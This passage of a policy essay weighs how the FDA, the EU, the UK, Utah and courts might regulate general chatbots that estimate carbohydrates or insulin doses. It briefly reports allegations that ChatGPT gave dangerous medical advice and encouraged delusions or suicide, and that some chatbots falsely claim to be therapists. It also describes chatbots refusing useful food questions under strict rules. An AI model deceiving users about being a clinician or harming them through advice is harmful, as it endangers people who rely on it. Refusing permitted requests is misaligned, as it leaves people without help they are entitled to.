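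The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, gave a more detailed answer in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It accepts the two axes as a way to think about risk but objects to using them as a new classification system. It wants the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device at all. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place the same product differently on the axes. The carbohydrate estimate shows that this problem is real, since the same reply can be harmless or dangerous depending on who receives it.

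The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warns that sharp boundaries between categories might lead companies to design products around the boundary instead of the danger. A chatbot maker could, for instance, remove the words "take 6 units" and leave "60 g ÷ 10 = 6" on the screen. The Chamber argues that the FDA should not presume a product is riskier because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. By that reasoning, recommending an insulin dose is on the riskier end, so strict rules on dosing would be compatible with the Chamber's case for restraint.

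Some patient advocates want the FDA to go further. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. This would break with the intended-use test. It fits how people use chatbots, since they ask ChatGPT about insulin even though OpenAI calls it a general assistant. But it would need a clear limit, or regulators could end up reviewing every chatbot that can answer a question about food.

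In response to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI, patients asked for stronger reporting of problems after products go on sale, while device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive.

#### Congress and the pace of change

In October 2026, a senator released draft legislation that would give the FDA new powers to oversee AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Such a law could settle the question of authority that the FDA's paper leaves open. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers already doubt that the agency's powers extend to products that do a doctor's work. In the US, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, and a chatbot that diagnoses and treats people would not fit neatly into either system.

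In a report summarised by the College of American Pathologists, Bill Cassidy, the doctor who chairs the Senate health committee, supports oversight of high-risk AI but urges the FDA to respect the limits Congress set when it excluded decision support software. Broader AI bills may not settle the FDA's role. Baker Donelson, a law firm, found that neither the federal AI framework nor a leading bill addressed how national AI policy would interact with the FDA's authority over devices.

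Formal rules could take years. Covington notes that for an earlier generation of AI devices, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later. The agency's leadership is also unsettled. Sara Brenner is taking over from Kyle Diamantas, who had led the FDA only since May (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

### Europe and the United Kingdom

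Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, whether a product is a medical device also depends on what its maker intends, but that intent is judged from the maker's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, rather than from any relevant evidence. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), which concerned an earlier version of the law, the EU's top court held that equipment that records brain signals is not a medical device unless its maker intends a medical purpose. The Petrie-Flom argument would therefore be harder to make in Europe, where a company's knowledge of how people use its chatbot counts for less.

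Once software qualifies as a medical device, EU law is fairly strict. Software that provides information for treatment decisions generally needs review by an independent body, and it moves into a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An insulin calculator clearly meets that description. The regulation's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and wellbeing, as well as general-purpose software, even when people use it in health care.

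The EU's AI Act also classes AI in a medical device that needs independent review as high risk, so it must meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set a start date of August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028. Chatbot makers already have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and developers of general-purpose models must document them, but neither rule requires checking whether a particular answer is correct.

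British device law also depends on the maker's stated purpose. In a 2023 blog post, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, wrote that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model that a company adapts or promotes for a medical purpose probably is one. Device law therefore gives a person who asks an ordinary chatbot for an insulin dose about as little protection in the UK as in France or the US.

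### Utah's staged approach

Utah is testing a way to let AI make medical decisions while limiting the harm from its mistakes. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical products. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

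This AI acts far more independently than a chatbot that estimates carbohydrates, but an unsuitable acne cream rarely does serious harm. Under the two-axis approach, a state might sensibly permit the prescription and worry more about the carbohydrate estimate.

If the doctors find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (3 ÷ 100). After 500 cases without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne, but someone who injects insulin for three meals a day takes about 1,100 mealtime doses a year, so a 0.6% error rate would mean six or seven serious errors a year.

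Insulin dosing would also need different stages, because a doctor can't approve every meal before the person eats, and a review the next day comes too late to undo a dose. A safer first stage would be what the FDA calls shadow deployment. The chatbot would estimate each meal without showing its answer, the person would dose as usual, and researchers would compare the hidden estimates with weighed portions.

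National law could eventually allow AI prescribing beyond pilots. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a House bill under which an AI could qualify as a prescriber if it had both state authorisation, which covers medical practice, and FDA approval, which covers the product.

### State laws on chatbots that pose as clinicians

Several states have passed laws to stop chatbots from posing as health professionals. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely suggest that a licensed person is giving the advice. Illinois went further in 2025 by prohibiting AI from providing therapy. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reports.

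State rules still differ, including on what chatbots must disclose and how companies may use AI in mental health, according to the Petrie-Flom Center essay *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026). Horowitz counts more than 200 state AI laws, most of them narrow. Some of these laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

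Laws against impersonation address only one cause of overreliance. They may help people who would trust a "Dr" more than a chatbot. But a chatbot that replies "I'm an AI, and this looks like about 60 g" complies fully, even if the plate holds 40 g of carbohydrate.

### Lawsuits

Even if regulators don't review a product before people use it, courts may make its developer pay for the harm it causes. Tech Policy Press reports in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (October 2026) that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and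 wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over several kinds of alleged harm, including harm from medical advice. These cases are usually harder to prove than the states' cases, because a private claimant generally has to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused their injury. An attorney general can often challenge misleading safety claims without proving that they injured a particular person.

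Someone might inject insulin for 60 g of carbohydrate because an OpenAI chatbot gave that estimate, when the meal contains only 40 g, and then lose consciousness while driving. If they sued OpenAI, they would have to prove what the chatbot answered and what was on the plate. Proving the answer may be impossible without a saved conversation, because the same photo can produce a different estimate the next day. OpenAI could argue that exercise or a wrong carbohydrate ratio caused the low glucose, and that the user ignored a warning to check the answer. In many states, a court would reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault.

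It is also unclear how far product liability law applies to a chatbot's words. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The companies later agreed to settle, so those claims never went to trial. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes an October 2026 draft from a House Democrat that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

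The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive that explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That could help the injured driver, though they would still need evidence of what the chatbot told them.

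Stricter regulation can make it harder for injured people to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a high-risk device blocks many claims under state law. This protection generally does not cover devices that reach the market by the easier route of showing similarity to an existing product, and a chatbot that has gone through no review does not have it either.

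### The case for stricter rules

People who want stricter rules can point out that two extra units of insulin lower glucose equally whether the advice came from a medical app or a general chatbot. Yet under the present test, which is based on a product's intended use, the app's maker has to show that its product is safe, while a company whose chatbot answers health questions from hundreds of millions of people does not. The test can even favour the less careful company, because a company that openly builds a dosing tool takes on the regulatory burden.

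Users often can't recognise a wrong answer, even with a warning beside it, so they can't make up for the lack of review. Developers run serious tests, but they choose what to measure and publish, and may leave out the figures a person with diabetes needs most. Lawsuits come after the injury and depend on evidence that few people keep.

If chatbots were regulated as medical devices in the US, their makers would also have to tell the FDA when they learn that a product may have caused a death or serious injury. Chatbot makers currently have no equivalent duty under device law. If they did, regulators could compare the number of reports with the number of relevant conversations, which the developers already know.

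### The case for lighter rules

Opponents reply that regulators should compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. If the FDA required approval for carbohydrate estimates, developers would probably have their chatbots refuse such questions, and people in restaurants would go back to guessing. The harm would be real but hard to detect, because people don't file reports when a chatbot refuses to give a useful answer.

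Approval also suits products that stay the same. A company could spend a year testing one model and have to sell it after a newer one had appeared, which would sometimes leave people with worse answers. A general chatbot also answers too many kinds of question to test them all in advance, and high approval costs could limit the market to the few companies able to afford them.

Broad rules might discourage the safety practices that regulators want. If safety testing and useful follow-up questions count as evidence that a chatbot is intended for medical use, a cautious company's lawyers may advise it to do less of both. The chatbot would still answer questions about food and insulin, but with a longer disclaimer, and the company would have less evidence about its mistakes.

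The case for strict rules is strongest when a chatbot recommends an insulin dose, because the consequences can be severe and authorised calculators already exist. The case for light rules is just as strong when someone wants ideas for dinner. Carbohydrate estimates are harder to regulate because they are ordinary food information for most people, but some people use them to calculate an insulin dose. Regulators could apply device rules to these estimates only when a company promotes them to people who take insulin, or when records or messages available to the chatbot indicate that the user is about to dose. The second condition would cover general chatbots, but it would also give companies a reason to avoid finding out who is asking.
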